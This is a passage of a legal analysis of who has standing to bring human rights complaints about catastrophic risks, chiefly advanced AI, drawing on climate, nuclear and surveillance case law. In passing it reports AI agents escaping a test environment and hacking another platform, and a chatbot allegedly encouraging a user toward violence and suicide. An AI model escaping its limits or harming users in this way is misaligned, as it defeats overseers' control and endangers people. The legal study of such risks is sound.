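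*Summers* did not clearly overrule the methyl bromide decision, which the D.C. Circuit still cited as authority in 2014. One can reconcile the two decisions because the statistics had to prove different things. Everybody lives under the ozone layer, so NRDC needed statistics only to show how harmful its members' exposure was, while the groups in *Summers* needed them to show that any member would be exposed at all.

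A later case about antibacterial soap fits this explanation. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let NRDC sue over one potentially dangerous ingredient because at least one member was frequently exposed to it. The court refused standing for another because NRDC had no evidence that its members were directly exposed to it.

Bensman's particular difficulty doesn't arise with a disaster that would kill everyone, because any member could be named as someone it would kill. The disaster may still not be likely enough, which is a separate problem.

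### A hypothetical one per cent

Suppose, purely hypothetically, that a state has 9 million residents and there is a 1% chance over ten years of an event that would kill them all. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 9,000,000 = 90,000. One resident applies to a court, which could ask either of two questions:

- **Magnitude:** how likely and how serious is the harm to her?
- **Distinctness:** how much greater is her risk than that of the people around her?

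She has a strong case on the magnitude of her risk, because her 1% risk of death is almost 1,300 times the lifetime risk of non-fatal cancer that the EPA calculated for methyl bromide. But she cannot show that her risk is distinct, because it is the same as the average resident's.

Two more hypothetical dangers show what each question leaves out. In the first, a pollutant will kill 1% of the population at random over the same ten years. In the second, a dam has a 1% chance of bursting and drowning all 1,000 people in one valley. In each case, an association whose 1,000 members are all exposed to the danger wants to sue.

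| Hypothetical danger | Risk to each exposed person | Expected deaths | Chance that at least one member dies | Magnitude | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event that kills everyone | 1% | 90,000 | 1% | Pass | Fail |
| Pollutant that kills at random | 1% | 90,000 | More than 99.99% | Pass | Fail |
| Dam above one valley | 1% | 10 | 1% | Pass | Pass |

The valley resident and the resident facing national disaster have the same chance of dying, but only the valley resident passes a test that requires a person's risk to differ from the general population's. If engineers discovered that the dam threatened the whole state equally, she would fail the test, although her own danger had not changed.

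The table also shows a limit to the reasoning in the methyl bromide case. The association whose members are exposed to pollution can say that some of them will almost certainly die, even though nobody knows which. The association facing a catastrophe cannot say this, because there is a 1% chance that all its members die and a 99% chance that none do. Recruiting more members would raise the expected number of deaths but not the probability that anyone is harmed. If a "substantial probability" means a substantial chance that at least one member suffers harm, this association cannot rely on expected deaths and must rely on the 1% risk to each member.

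### Which question courts should ask

The Plaumann rule at the EU's Court of Justice tests almost solely for distinctness, while the European Court of Human Rights' high-intensity exposure test combines distinctness with magnitude. The UN Human Rights Committee's requirement of a violation "specific to each of them" could mean either that each person must be affected or that each must be affected differently.

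National courts also disagree. *Victims in Climate Litigation* (Mayer, 2026) cites an English ruling that a "generalized future risk of harm to the global community" does not make someone a victim under the Human Rights Act. The Brussels Court of Appeal has suggested that victim status in climate cases could extend to "each individual on the planet".

The main argument for requiring distinctness is the practical one the Strasbourg court made in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, that almost anyone could otherwise challenge national policy. But this does not show that a person with a 1% chance of being killed is unaffected, and a court could limit the number of claims by hearing one test case.

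A magnitude test has no obvious threshold, and its result can depend on the period chosen. The hypothetical 1% risk over ten years is about 0.1% a year, and the methyl bromide judges reversed themselves after converting an annual risk to a lifetime risk. The test also requires a credible estimate, which the collider claimants did not have.

Courts should measure the size of a risk by the applicant's own chance of being harmed, not by expected deaths. With a world population of about 8 billion, a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth amounts to eight expected deaths, comparable to a serious industrial accident, but the applicant's own chance of dying is one in a billion. Eight expected deaths may justify stricter regulation without making her a victim.

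Mayer objects instead that harm to society, such as a higher death rate, does not necessarily produce individual victims, because the link between one state's emissions and one person's death is too remote. This is a strong argument about climate change, where each state adds a little to a global problem and a person's fate depends on many other things. It would not apply to a collider that destroyed the Earth, since one machine would have killed everybody directly. Like Sefkow-Werner, Mayer does not think admitting everyone as a victim would necessarily create an *actio popularis*.

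## Who could complain about catastrophic AI risk before harm occurs

No complaint against a state for failing to prevent an AI catastrophe is known to have reached the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg or the UN human rights bodies in Geneva. None is known from national courts either, although a lower-court case could easily go unnoticed abroad. Any account of who could bring such a complaint is therefore a prediction based on decisions about other dangers.

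So far, people who fear such a catastrophe have sued companies. On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they rely on California's unfair competition law and say the dangers have forced them to divert resources from other work. Florida also asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other US states sued the company in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

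*Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal court opinions, counts 24 AI cases with governments as defendants. Eight concerned intellectual property, including Stephen Thaler's attempts to make the US patent office recognise AI systems as inventors.

### A duty without a claimant

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. Their argument has three steps:

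1. **Precaution.** The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies outside environmental law too.
2. **Right to life.** States must protect people from grave threats even when these are uncertain and not imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" in its General Comment 36, and the European Court has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir.
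3. **Regulation.** States must therefore regulate AI development, including by private companies, although experts disagree about the danger. For dangerous activities, the duty covers licensing, operation, security and supervision.

The second step is more persuasive about the duty than about who can enforce it. The Committee endorsed precaution for environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development, not for technology in general. In the European cases, the Court held that the authorities should have acted earlier, but the applicants were survivors and bereaved relatives who complained after the waste site had exploded and the reservoir had flooded people's homes.

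Druzin and colleagues expect litigants to test the duty before human rights bodies, as climate campaigners have done. They do not consider who would qualify as a victim, although most of the individual climate complaints failed on that point.

### Six claimants

Suppose a state that accepts both complaint procedures, as France does, lets companies sell advanced AI systems with little supervision. Six claimants complain that the state is failing to protect life from an AI catastrophe.

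| Claimant | Element met | Element missing | European Court | UN Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resident citing expert forecasts | Gravity of the harm | Convincing evidence of a risk to her personally | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Patient on life support | Particular vulnerability | Likelihood of an attack | Possible, if limited to hospital security | Only if an attack is imminent |
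| Person already harmed by an AI incident | Actual harm | Link between that harm and a catastrophe | Good prospects for the past harm only | Good prospects for the past harm only |
| Child | Possibly a longer period of exposure | An imminent or distinct risk | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| City | Practical interest in protecting its services | Right to apply | Excluded | Excluded |
| Association against AI risk | Purpose and organisation | An exception covering AI | Depends on a new exception | Excluded in its own name |

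**The ordinary resident** could cite forecasts of catastrophe. ABC News reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of the researchers surveyed agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

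But these figures do not show that the state's inaction will probably kill her. Amodei's estimate includes outcomes she might survive, and the survey counts opinions without explaining how the deaths would happen. The German Constitutional Court required a coherent account of the danger even from someone who feared the end of the world. Even if the resident gave such an account, she would face the same risk as everyone else. The European Court would probably reject her complaint under the high-intensity exposure test or the general rules on future violations, and the UN Committee would look for an imminent violation specific to her.

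Complaints from people much closer to a danger have failed. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station did not show that renewing its licence put them in "specific, grave, and imminent danger". Druzin and colleagues cite the case as an example of the restrictive approach.

One real claimant resembles this resident, although he sued a company. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a man living in Hawaii explains that he asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could demonstrate adequate safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. He had already spent two years trying to persuade legislators to create an office of AI safety. His grievance was partly with governments that had failed to act, but as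 a US resident he could not take it to the European Court of Human Rights or the UN human rights treaty bodies.

**The patient** depends on a ventilator in a hospital whose systems an attacker could disable with the help of AI. Her illness sets her apart from the public, and she cannot protect herself by staying indoors, as the Swiss women could. However, people in a similar medical condition lost in *Ada Rossi and Others v. Italy* (2008), which the European Court of Human Rights includes in its summary on potential victims. They depended on artificial nutrition and hydration, and complained about a ruling that let a father stop the same care for his daughter. The Court held that they were not victims because the ruling concerned someone else's circumstances and would not bind the authorities in their own cases.

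The ventilator patient is better placed in one respect, because an attack could kill her without any official making a decision about her. But she would have to show that someone was likely to launch one. Useful evidence would include an audit that found unrepaired weaknesses, recent attacks on similar hospitals and the lack of a working backup.

She might succeed with such evidence, because the right to life requires states to make hospitals take appropriate measures to protect patients, even when there is no specific threat. The obvious remedy would be equipment that works offline, so the judgment would concern hospital security and might not mention the regulation of AI models. It would still be useful, because hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack would also save lives in a wider disaster.

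**The child** can usually argue that she will face a danger for longer than an adult. This argument is weaker for AI than for climate change if the danger lies in the near future. Suppose the risk of death is 1% a year for ten years and negligible afterwards. A ten-year-old and a fifty-year-old who would otherwise both live through the decade have the same total risk, 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the danger comes later, the child faces a greater total risk because of her age, but the harm is less imminent.

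The European Court can also refuse victim status when the effects are only a short time away. In *Djeri and Others v. Latvia* (2024), one applicant was already at pre-school but had not reached the second stage, to which the disputed language rules applied, and the Court did not accept her as a victim.

**The city** may run water systems and emergency services that an AI-enabled attack could disable, but it cannot complain under either procedure. The Strasbourg court treats it as a governmental body, and the Optional Protocol admits only individuals. National courts may be more open, as they were to the French municipality of Grande-Synthe. Florida and eight other states are suing OpenAI, which shows that public authorities can sue in domestic courts. A city could also obtain official findings about local dangers, which its residents could later use in an international complaint. If the mayor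 applied in her own name, she would have to pass the same test as the ordinary resident.

### What past AI incidents can prove

A person already harmed by an AI system does not need the rules on potential victims. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes one case in which a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. If this had happened in Europe, the father could complain to the European Court of Human Rights as an indirect victim after going through the national courts. He would have to identify what the state did wrong, such as failing to require safeguards for suicidal users.

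His complaint might lead the Court to examine general regulation. *Kotilainen* began with one school shooting but concerned safeguards against the misuse of firearms. A ruling that a state must require safety tests before companies release chatbots could also reduce larger dangers. But the Court would consider tests relevant to the son's death, and these might not include tests of whether a model can design a pathogen or escape its operators' control.

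In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and software (Athrappully 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Hugging Face suffered an identifiable harm. A user whose private data the agents had copied could also complain of a specific loss, and so could a patient if agents copied her records from a government health portal. But these harms would not make any of them a victim of a future catastrophe that might kill everyone.

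Such an incident is still useful evidence that the danger exists. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and acknowledged that agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed". A complainant can now argue from more than theory that systems can escape their intended limits. But she must also connect a computer intrusion to mass death, and explain why the precautions that limited the damage in this incident would fail in a later one. The Polynesian islanders had a similar difficulty, because an accident during one nuclear test did not persuade the Commission that the next tests were likely to harm them.

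The American plaintiffs in the November lawsuit use past incidents in the same way. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, which carries their press release, mentions a false police report and intrusions into private companies and government databases. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post by a non-lawyer, argues that American courts are reluctant to speculate about new ways of causing death and prefer to stop conduct that resembles something already known to be dangerous, a resemblance that past incidents help to establish.

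### How an AI association would meet the 2024 criteria

The association has better prospects than the ordinary resident or the child, but only if the European Court extends its climate rule to AI. It could easily meet the lawful establishment criterion by registering as a non-profit. Its statutes should commit it to defending people's lives and health against AI, since a general commitment to "responsible technology" might not count as a dedicated human rights purpose.

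Representativeness is harder to establish. The Swiss association spoke for older women, whom heat particularly endangers, but when a danger threatens everyone, there is no obvious group for an association to represent. An association concerned with AI risk would do best to combine a large membership with an expert board, since twenty computer scientists would represent few people and a petition with 50,000 signatures would not show expertise. It should also include people who face specific threats, such as patients who depend on hospital equipment, and refuse money from AI developers, because a government could otherwise accuse it of acting for a competitor.

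Even a well-prepared association would have to overcome *Cannavacciuolo*, in which a chamber confined the rule to climate change. Portela Giráldez, in *Not a Leg to Stand on*, objects that applicants must guess whether a changing panel of judges will find their circumstances exceptional. He also notes that the Italian associations had standing in their national courts. National standing would help an AI association but would not be enough, and a second exception would probably have to come from the Grand Chamber.

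### Whether AI could be a second exception beside climate

Some of the reasons the Court gave in 2024 directly concerned associations. Others, such as scientific agreement and international targets, made the case easier to decide once the Court had granted an association standing.

#### A common concern of humankind

World leaders have described AI in similar terms. Druzin and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, telling the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke of an "existential threat" in January 2024. An engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI system could cross borders as easily as greenhouse gases do.

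But speeches do not have the legal weight of the climate treaties, which use the phrase "common concern of humankind". The Council of Europe's AI convention deals with risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not specifically address extinction. A government could add that nuclear war and pandemics concern humanity too, so if common concern were enough, the exception would also cover them. The association would need another reason to distinguish AI.

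#### Sharing burdens between generations

Extinction would deprive today's children of most of their lives, and they cannot vote. An error could also be irreversible, which was part of the Court's reasoning about climate change. But if the catastrophe is only a few years away, it threatens today's voters as well as their children, which gives those voters a selfish reason to demand protection. Voters who burn fossil fuels, by contrast, may leave much of the damage to others.

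The burdens of caution are also harder to allocate for AI than for climate change. Cutting emissions costs people money now and mainly benefits later generations. Slowing AI might protect later generations from a catastrophe but deprive them of medical advances. Druzin and colleagues note that UNESCO encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, including against disease outbreaks. This makes the intergenerational argument less one-sided than for the climate, though it doesn't mean that states may ignore the danger.

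#### Scientific agreement

Developers' own warnings are unusually good evidence for the association. According to Athrappully, the November complaint in California cites a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told the US financial regulator that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of its products to investors, but it has a legal reason to mention even remote risks. The filing therefore proves that Anthropic considers such an incident possible, but not that it is likely. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, who called the risks "much larger" than a single nuclear power station melting down.

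Druzin and colleagues, who want AI regulated, acknowledge that experts have reached no consensus on whether it threatens humanity's existence. In the survey they cite, most respondents did not agree with the statement about catastrophe. They also quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential risks are disputed. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a role for governments somewhat like that of the IPCC. But it describes continuing disagreement about loss of control, whereas the Swiss applicants could rely on settled science about the causes and effects of warming.

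The association could reduce this difficulty by relying mainly on the risk of misuse. Nobody disputes that a contagious virus can kill millions, so the disagreement would be about how much AI helps someone make one and whether safeguards work. Its case would resemble one about nuclear power, where the danger is known. A case based on loss of control would be closer to the collider cases, because experts still disagree about whether and how the harm would arise.

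#### Agreed international targets

The Court could compare Swiss policy with the Paris Agreement's temperature limits and with Switzerland's own missed targets. No treaty sets a maximum acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe or a national limit on dangerous systems. Judges who declared a country's AI policy inadequate would therefore have to choose the standard themselves.

Judges would have more law to rely on if the association complained about procedure. According to the Council of Europe, states are expected under its AI convention to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights throughout an AI system's life. In *Greenpeace Nordic*, the court required a state to assess a dangerous activity before authorising it, and judges can check whether an assessment exists without deciding how much risk is acceptable. The association's best complaint is therefore that the government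 has never properly assessed the danger or given any authority the power to deal with it.

#### Collective action as the only means

The argument for association standing that applies best to catastrophic AI risk is that individuals realistically cannot complain themselves. A catastrophe would expose everyone in the country to much the same danger, so almost no individual could pass the high-intensity exposure test. People harmed in smaller incidents could apply, but their cases would not necessarily cover the larger danger. On Judge Krenc's reasoning in *Cannavacciuolo*, an association should then be able to complain.

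A government could reply that people can influence AI policy by voting rather than suing, and that the patient on life support has a remedy of her own. Neither reply is fully satisfactory. The Court admitted the Swiss association's complaint even though Swiss voters had recently rejected a climate law, and the patient can challenge weak hospital security but not the whole failure to regulate.

*Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* (2026) points out that collective action is not always suitable or available. In a country that restricts campaign groups, an exception that lets associations complain would not help ordinary residents.

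#### The record of state failure

The Court also treated climate change differently because of the "widely acknowledged inadequacy of past State action" (quoted in ClientEarth's *Victim or not*), which had increased the danger. Governments had negotiated about the climate for three decades and missed targets they had accepted. They have regulated advanced AI for only a few years, and many would deny that they have failed. President Trump, for example, has so far encouraged developers to police themselves. An association would need to document specific failures in its own country, such as an official warning the government ignored.

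A chamber would probably reject the second exception today. Collective action strongly supports it and common concern supports it somewhat, but the lack of scientific agreement and international targets counts heavily against it. An AI treaty with measurable duties would change this assessment more than another alarming forecast.

Meanwhile, if a national court refused to consider the association's claim that the government had broken an existing law, the association might bring a narrower complaint in its own right about being denied access to a court, as the Swiss association successfully did. Its national lawsuit would have to be one that would directly decide a civil right of its members.

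### The surveillance analogy

Developers may train dangerous systems in private for months before the public hears of them. If the authorities also keep their safety assessments secret and no court can review them, a resident might argue that she is in the same position as Roman Zakharov, because everyone could be affected, nobody can find out how, and there is no effective remedy. On this argument, any resident could complain.

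The comparison fails because the Russian state had itself created a system for intercepting calls, whereas the resident complains that her government has not controlled private companies. She is in the same position as the unsuccessful applicant in *Casarini*. The Court grants victim status more readily when the state itself restricts people. In *Colon v. the Netherlands* (2012), a man could challenge random police searches in part of Amsterdam because he might reasonably want to go there, even though it was uncertain whether the police would search him.

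AI developers also disclose much about the risks. The plaintiffs in California built much of their case from executives' public statements, whereas targets of secret surveillance could never build a case this way. Some facts may be unknown to everyone, since the complaint describes advanced models as "black boxes" that even the companies do not fully understand. Such ignorance justifies requiring more research, but it differs from a government's refusal to disclose what it knows.

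The analogy works better in two narrower situations. If a state secretly used AI to read everyone's messages, the *Zakharov* test would apply directly, but only to the invasion of privacy, not to the risk of mass death. If a government had tested a dangerous model and hidden the results, an applicant could ask the Court to require less evidence of danger, for example by applying the *Esbester* standard of reasonable likelihood.

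### When the developer is abroad

An American or Chinese AI system could harm many people in other countries. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state must address threats from its territory to people abroad, and that this principle "clearly" covers AI. They rely on the Inter-American Court's approach to jurisdiction, which the European Court rejected in *Duarte Agostinho*. A resident of Lisbon therefore cannot challenge British supervision of a London developer in the European Court, and she cannot bring any case there against the United States or China.

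She can complain about what Portugal does to protect people in Portugal. A claim could concern:

- **Products on the market.** The authorities may have let a foreign company sell a system without checking serious risks that they have the power to check.
- **Essential services.** They may have left hospitals, power grids or water systems open to attacks that foreign AI systems make easier.
- **Preparation.** They may have no plan to detect an engineered epidemic, keep hospitals running or warn the public.
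- **Activities at home.** They may fail to supervise a foreign company's data centre or testing on Portuguese territory.

The claim about products only covers AI systems sold in Portugal. A sales ban there would not stop a system that escaped from a laboratory in California. Complaints about defences and preparation are more practical, because these measures would protect residents wherever the danger began. Such complaints would be of little use against an event that killed everyone regardless of national defences, which only the state with power over the developer could prevent.

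An EU government can also point out that the European Commission supervises the most powerful general-purpose models. Nobody can bring the EU before the Strasbourg court, so a claimant should focus on measures that national governments still control, such as hospital security and emergency planning.

Canada provides a real example of harm that crosses a border. In April 2026 the law firm Edelson PC filed seven lawsuits for families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and it lists them among its cases against AI companies (Edelson PC, 2026). The families could also complain to the UN Human Rights Committee about Canada, which has joined the Optional Protocol, if they first went through the Canadian courts and could show that the authorities had failed to protect the victims. They could not complain to the Committee about the United States, where OpenAI has its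 headquarters.

### Starting in the national courts

The association and the patient would be the most useful claimants to bring together. She can provide evidence of a personal danger, and the association can pay for experts and continue if her health worsens. They should take these steps before applying to an international body:

1. **Ask for a specific measure.** They should write to an authority that has power to act, for example asking the health ministry to test whether hospitals could keep patients alive during a prolonged cyberattack. They should rely on an existing legal duty where they can, because courts are reluctant to order parliament to pass a law.
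2. **Request the evidence.** Freedom of information law may give them audits, incident reports and emergency plans. A refusal will help to show that the authorities hold evidence the claimants cannot obtain.
3. **Bring the case with full personal evidence.** The patient should submit medical records and proof of the hospital's weaknesses. The association should file its statutes, membership figures and accounts, which the Austrian association Global 2000 failed to give Strasbourg in full.
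4. **Explain the danger in stages.** An expert should describe how an attack would begin, why existing defences might fail and how people would die. The claimants should answer the best evidence against them and state which points remain uncertain.
5. **Raise the human rights arguments.** They should invoke the right to life and the right to private life from the beginning, so that national judges can rule on both. If the danger is close, they should request urgent measures.
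6. **Appeal as far as possible.** They must normally use every effective appeal, even an untested one, including a constitutional complaint where one is available.
7. **Choose the international body.** The association can apply only to Strasbourg. The patient could go to Geneva instead, but if her state has a reservation like France's, she should decide before she applies to either body.

The national case may be worth bringing even if both international bodies would reject the claimants. A national judge can order the health ministry to fix a known weakness without first deciding whether everyone in the country is a victim of catastrophic AI risk.

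## Claims by states and advisory opinions

A state that sues another state over a shared danger does not have to prove that anyone is a victim. The European Convention and the Optional Protocol require victim status only from private complainants. Treaties are promises between states, so a party unharmed by a breach can often still ask the other party to comply. But it needs a court with jurisdiction over the other state, and it must accept the harm that suing does to diplomatic relations.

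### State complaints under the human rights treaties

Under Article 33 of the European Convention, any party can bring a case over another party's breach, even if the breach affects none of its own citizens. In 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained about the Greek military government's treatment of Greeks. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the Court accepted that a state may challenge a law in itself if the text is clear enough to make the breach immediately apparent. In *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2014), it confirmed that states may complain about systemic problems in another country. An individual normally could not bring either kind of complaint because of the ban on *actio popularis*.

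Suppose Ireland thinks Britain is failing to supervise a dangerous AI developer in London. After *Duarte Agostinho*, Ireland probably could not complain about the danger to people in Ireland, because they are outside British jurisdiction. But it could complain about the danger to people in Britain. If it won and Britain made the developer take proper precautions, Irish residents would be safer too.

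Ireland would still face two legal obstacles. States, like individuals, must exhaust domestic remedies unless they are challenging legislation or a general practice, and it is unclear whether a failure to regulate counts as a practice. The Court has not said how it would apply its "real and imminent" test for the right to life, which refers to a specific applicant, when the applicant is a state.

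Article 41 of the Covenant offers a much weaker procedure, available only if both states have accepted it. The complaining state writes to the other, and if they have not settled the matter within six months, either may refer it to the UN Human Rights Committee. The Committee tries to help them reach an agreement. If it fails, it reports the facts and the two states' arguments but does not rule on whether either state broke the Covenant.

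No state is known to have used Article 41. The United States and the United Kingdom have accepted it, although neither lets individuals complain to the Committee. Another state that has accepted it could therefore start a formal procedure against the United States over AI, though it could not obtain a ruling. China has not ratified the Covenant, so no state can use the procedure against it.

### Obligations owed to all states

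The International Court of Justice (ICJ) was slower to let states sue in the common interest. In 1966 it rejected a case by Ethiopia and Liberia against South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. The judges split evenly, and the President's casting vote decided that the two states had no legal interest of their own. The court compared their claim to an *actio popularis*, which it said international law did not recognise.

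Four years later, in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the Court described obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to the international community as a whole. Its examples included the bans on aggression and genocide and the "basic rights of the human person", such as protection from slavery. The remark did not affect the result. Belgium lost its case against Spain, which it had brought on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company.

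In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), the Court first relied on a similar idea to give a state standing. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, whom former prisoners accused of torture. The Court held that every party to the UN Convention against Torture has an interest in the others' compliance, so Belgium did not have to show that Senegal's inaction had specially affected it. Lawyers call such obligations *erga omnes partes* because a state owes them to all the other parties to a treaty.

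*The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022) extended this reasoning to the Genocide Convention. The Gambia, a West African country, accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that Bangladesh, where hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled, was the state specially affected. The Court held that The Gambia could still sue. The Court had already ordered Myanmar in January 2020 to protect the Rohingya while the case continued.

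Under Article 48 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility (2001), a state that has suffered no injury may invoke another's responsibility if the obligation protects a collective interest of a group that includes it, or is owed to the international community as a whole. In its climate opinion, reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the Court explained that the uninjured state can ask for the breach to stop, for guarantees that it will not happen again, and for reparation for those harmed. It cannot claim compensation for itself, but this matters little to a government that wants to prevent a catastrophe.

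### Which states accept the Court's jurisdiction

Even when a state has standing, the ICJ can decide its case only if both states have consented to the Court's jurisdiction. States can consent through a treaty, an agreement to submit a particular dispute, or a general declaration that covers legal disputes with other states that have made one. Belgium relied on the Convention against Torture and The Gambia on the Genocide Convention. No comparable treaty on AI gives the Court jurisdiction, so a claimant would probably have to rely on general declarations by both states.

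| State with leading AI developers | General declaration |
|---|---|
| United States | Ended in 1986 |
| China | None by the People's Republic |
| France | Ended in 1974 |
| United Kingdom | In force, with exceptions |
| Canada | In force, with exceptions |

A state could not sue the United States or China over AI without that country's consent. Britain has accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice by declaration, but the declaration excludes disputes with current and former members of the Commonwealth. Vanuatu, which led the campaign for the court's climate opinion, is a Commonwealth member and so could not rely on it to sue Britain.

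### How the Marshall Islands lost

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a small Pacific state where the United States had tested nuclear weapons from 1946 to 1958, sued nine states that it said possessed such weapons. It argued that they had breached a duty, meant to protect the whole world, to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm. It based this duty on customary law and Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

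Only the Marshall Islands' cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead at the International Court of Justice, because those three states had made general declarations accepting its jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited the other six, including the United States, China and France, to accept jurisdiction, and none did. The judgment in the British case is *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016).

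The Court can decide only a dispute that already exists when the applicant sues. The two states must hold clearly opposite views about whether one of them is meeting its obligations, and the respondent must have been aware of this, or unable to be unaware of it. A formal protest or prior negotiation is not normally necessary. The Marshall Islands put forward four kinds of evidence:

- **Public statements.** In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear states to intensify their efforts. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, it declared that they were failing in their legal duties. The Court considered the first statement an appeal rather than an accusation. The second did not specify what Britain had done wrong, and Britain had not attended.
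- **The lawsuit itself.** The Court held that suing cannot create the dispute on which the suit depends, because the respondent would have no chance to react beforehand.
- **Votes at the United Nations.** The Marshall Islands had voted for a 2013 disarmament resolution and Britain against it. The Court answered that such resolutions contain many proposals, so a vote does not reveal a state's position on each.
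- **British conduct.** Britain was modernising its weapons and maintained that this was lawful. The Court held that this did not prove a dispute, since Britain could not have known that the Marshall Islands was accusing it of a breach.

The judges divided eight to eight, and President Ronny Abraham's casting vote ended the case without a ruling on disarmament. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* reports that the court dismissed the cases against India and Pakistan by nine votes to seven.

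In *The International Law Gaze*, Alvarez-Jimenez accuses the Court of bowing to the nuclear powers. Six of the eight judges who voted for Britain came from countries with nuclear weapons, and none of the eight dissenters did. This helps explain the suspicion, though it doesn't prove that nationality influenced their votes. Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf made a narrower criticism in *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, arguing that his colleagues had failed to distinguish the British case from the other two, and that the evidence showed a dispute was already emerging before the Marshall Islands sued.

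The majority's concern about fair warning is reasonable, but it hardly justified dismissing the case, because by the time of the judgment nobody could doubt that the two governments disagreed. Until February 2017, the Marshall Islands could have written to the British government and sued again, which would have taken everyone more time without telling Britain anything new. Britain then changed its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. The declaration now excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent, and it requires six months' written notice of any claim.

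A government worried about AI can easily avoid the Marshall Islands' mistake by writing to the respondent before filing a case. The letter would name the developers and the missing safeguards, explain which obligation this breaches and ask for an answer. But the respondent can then withdraw or narrow its consent to the court's jurisdiction before the case is filed.

Britain raised four other objections that the Court did not need to decide, including that a ruling would affect the interests of nuclear states not taking part in the case and that it would have no practical effect. A government accused of failing to control AI could make similar objections, because AI developers in its country compete with companies in countries that the Court has no jurisdiction over.

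### Who may ask for an advisory opinion

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question. Other UN bodies may ask about questions within their own field of work if the Assembly authorises them. Individuals, associations and single governments may not ask, so a government that wants an opinion must persuade enough others to vote for the request. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so it can request an opinion without the consent of the United States or China.

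An advisory opinion does not bind the states it concerns or the body that asked for it. Global Issues' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court's opinion* (2023) describes such opinions as carrying "legal authority and moral weight". If an opinion identifies an obligation under an existing treaty, that treaty still binds its parties, and national judges can use the opinion to interpret the treaty.

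The European Court has a different advisory procedure under Protocol No. 16 to the Convention. In states that have ratified the protocol, such as France, the highest courts may ask the Court how to interpret Convention rights in a case they are deciding. If one of France's highest courts were hearing an association's claim about AI, it could ask how the right to life applies to catastrophic risks. The answer would not be binding, but it might save the association several years of litigation.

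### How the climate opinion came about

From the beginning, students from the Pacific islands drove the campaign for the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *State obligations under international law and their consequences* (2025). Vanuatu took up the idea, and more than 130 states came to support it. The UN General Assembly requested the opinion by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Requesting International Court of Justice Provide Advisory Opinion*.

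The request of 29 March 2023 contained two questions, one on states' obligations to protect the climate and the other on the legal consequences for states whose acts or omissions had significantly harmed it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) describes a two-year process with record participation by states and international organisations. The Court answered both questions unanimously on 23 July 2025.

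Apart from what it said about future generations, several of its findings could help with other shared dangers:

- **Human rights.** Climate change may impair the right to life, among others. States must therefore take measures to protect the climate, which may include regulating private companies.
- **Private companies.** A state that fails to regulate them with due diligence is responsible for its own failure. Nobody has to prove that it controlled the companies.
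- **Causation.** A state can be responsible for a breach whether or not it has caused damage. A claimant needs a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link only to obtain reparation.
- **Several states.** An injured state can invoke the responsibility of one polluter without suing all the others.
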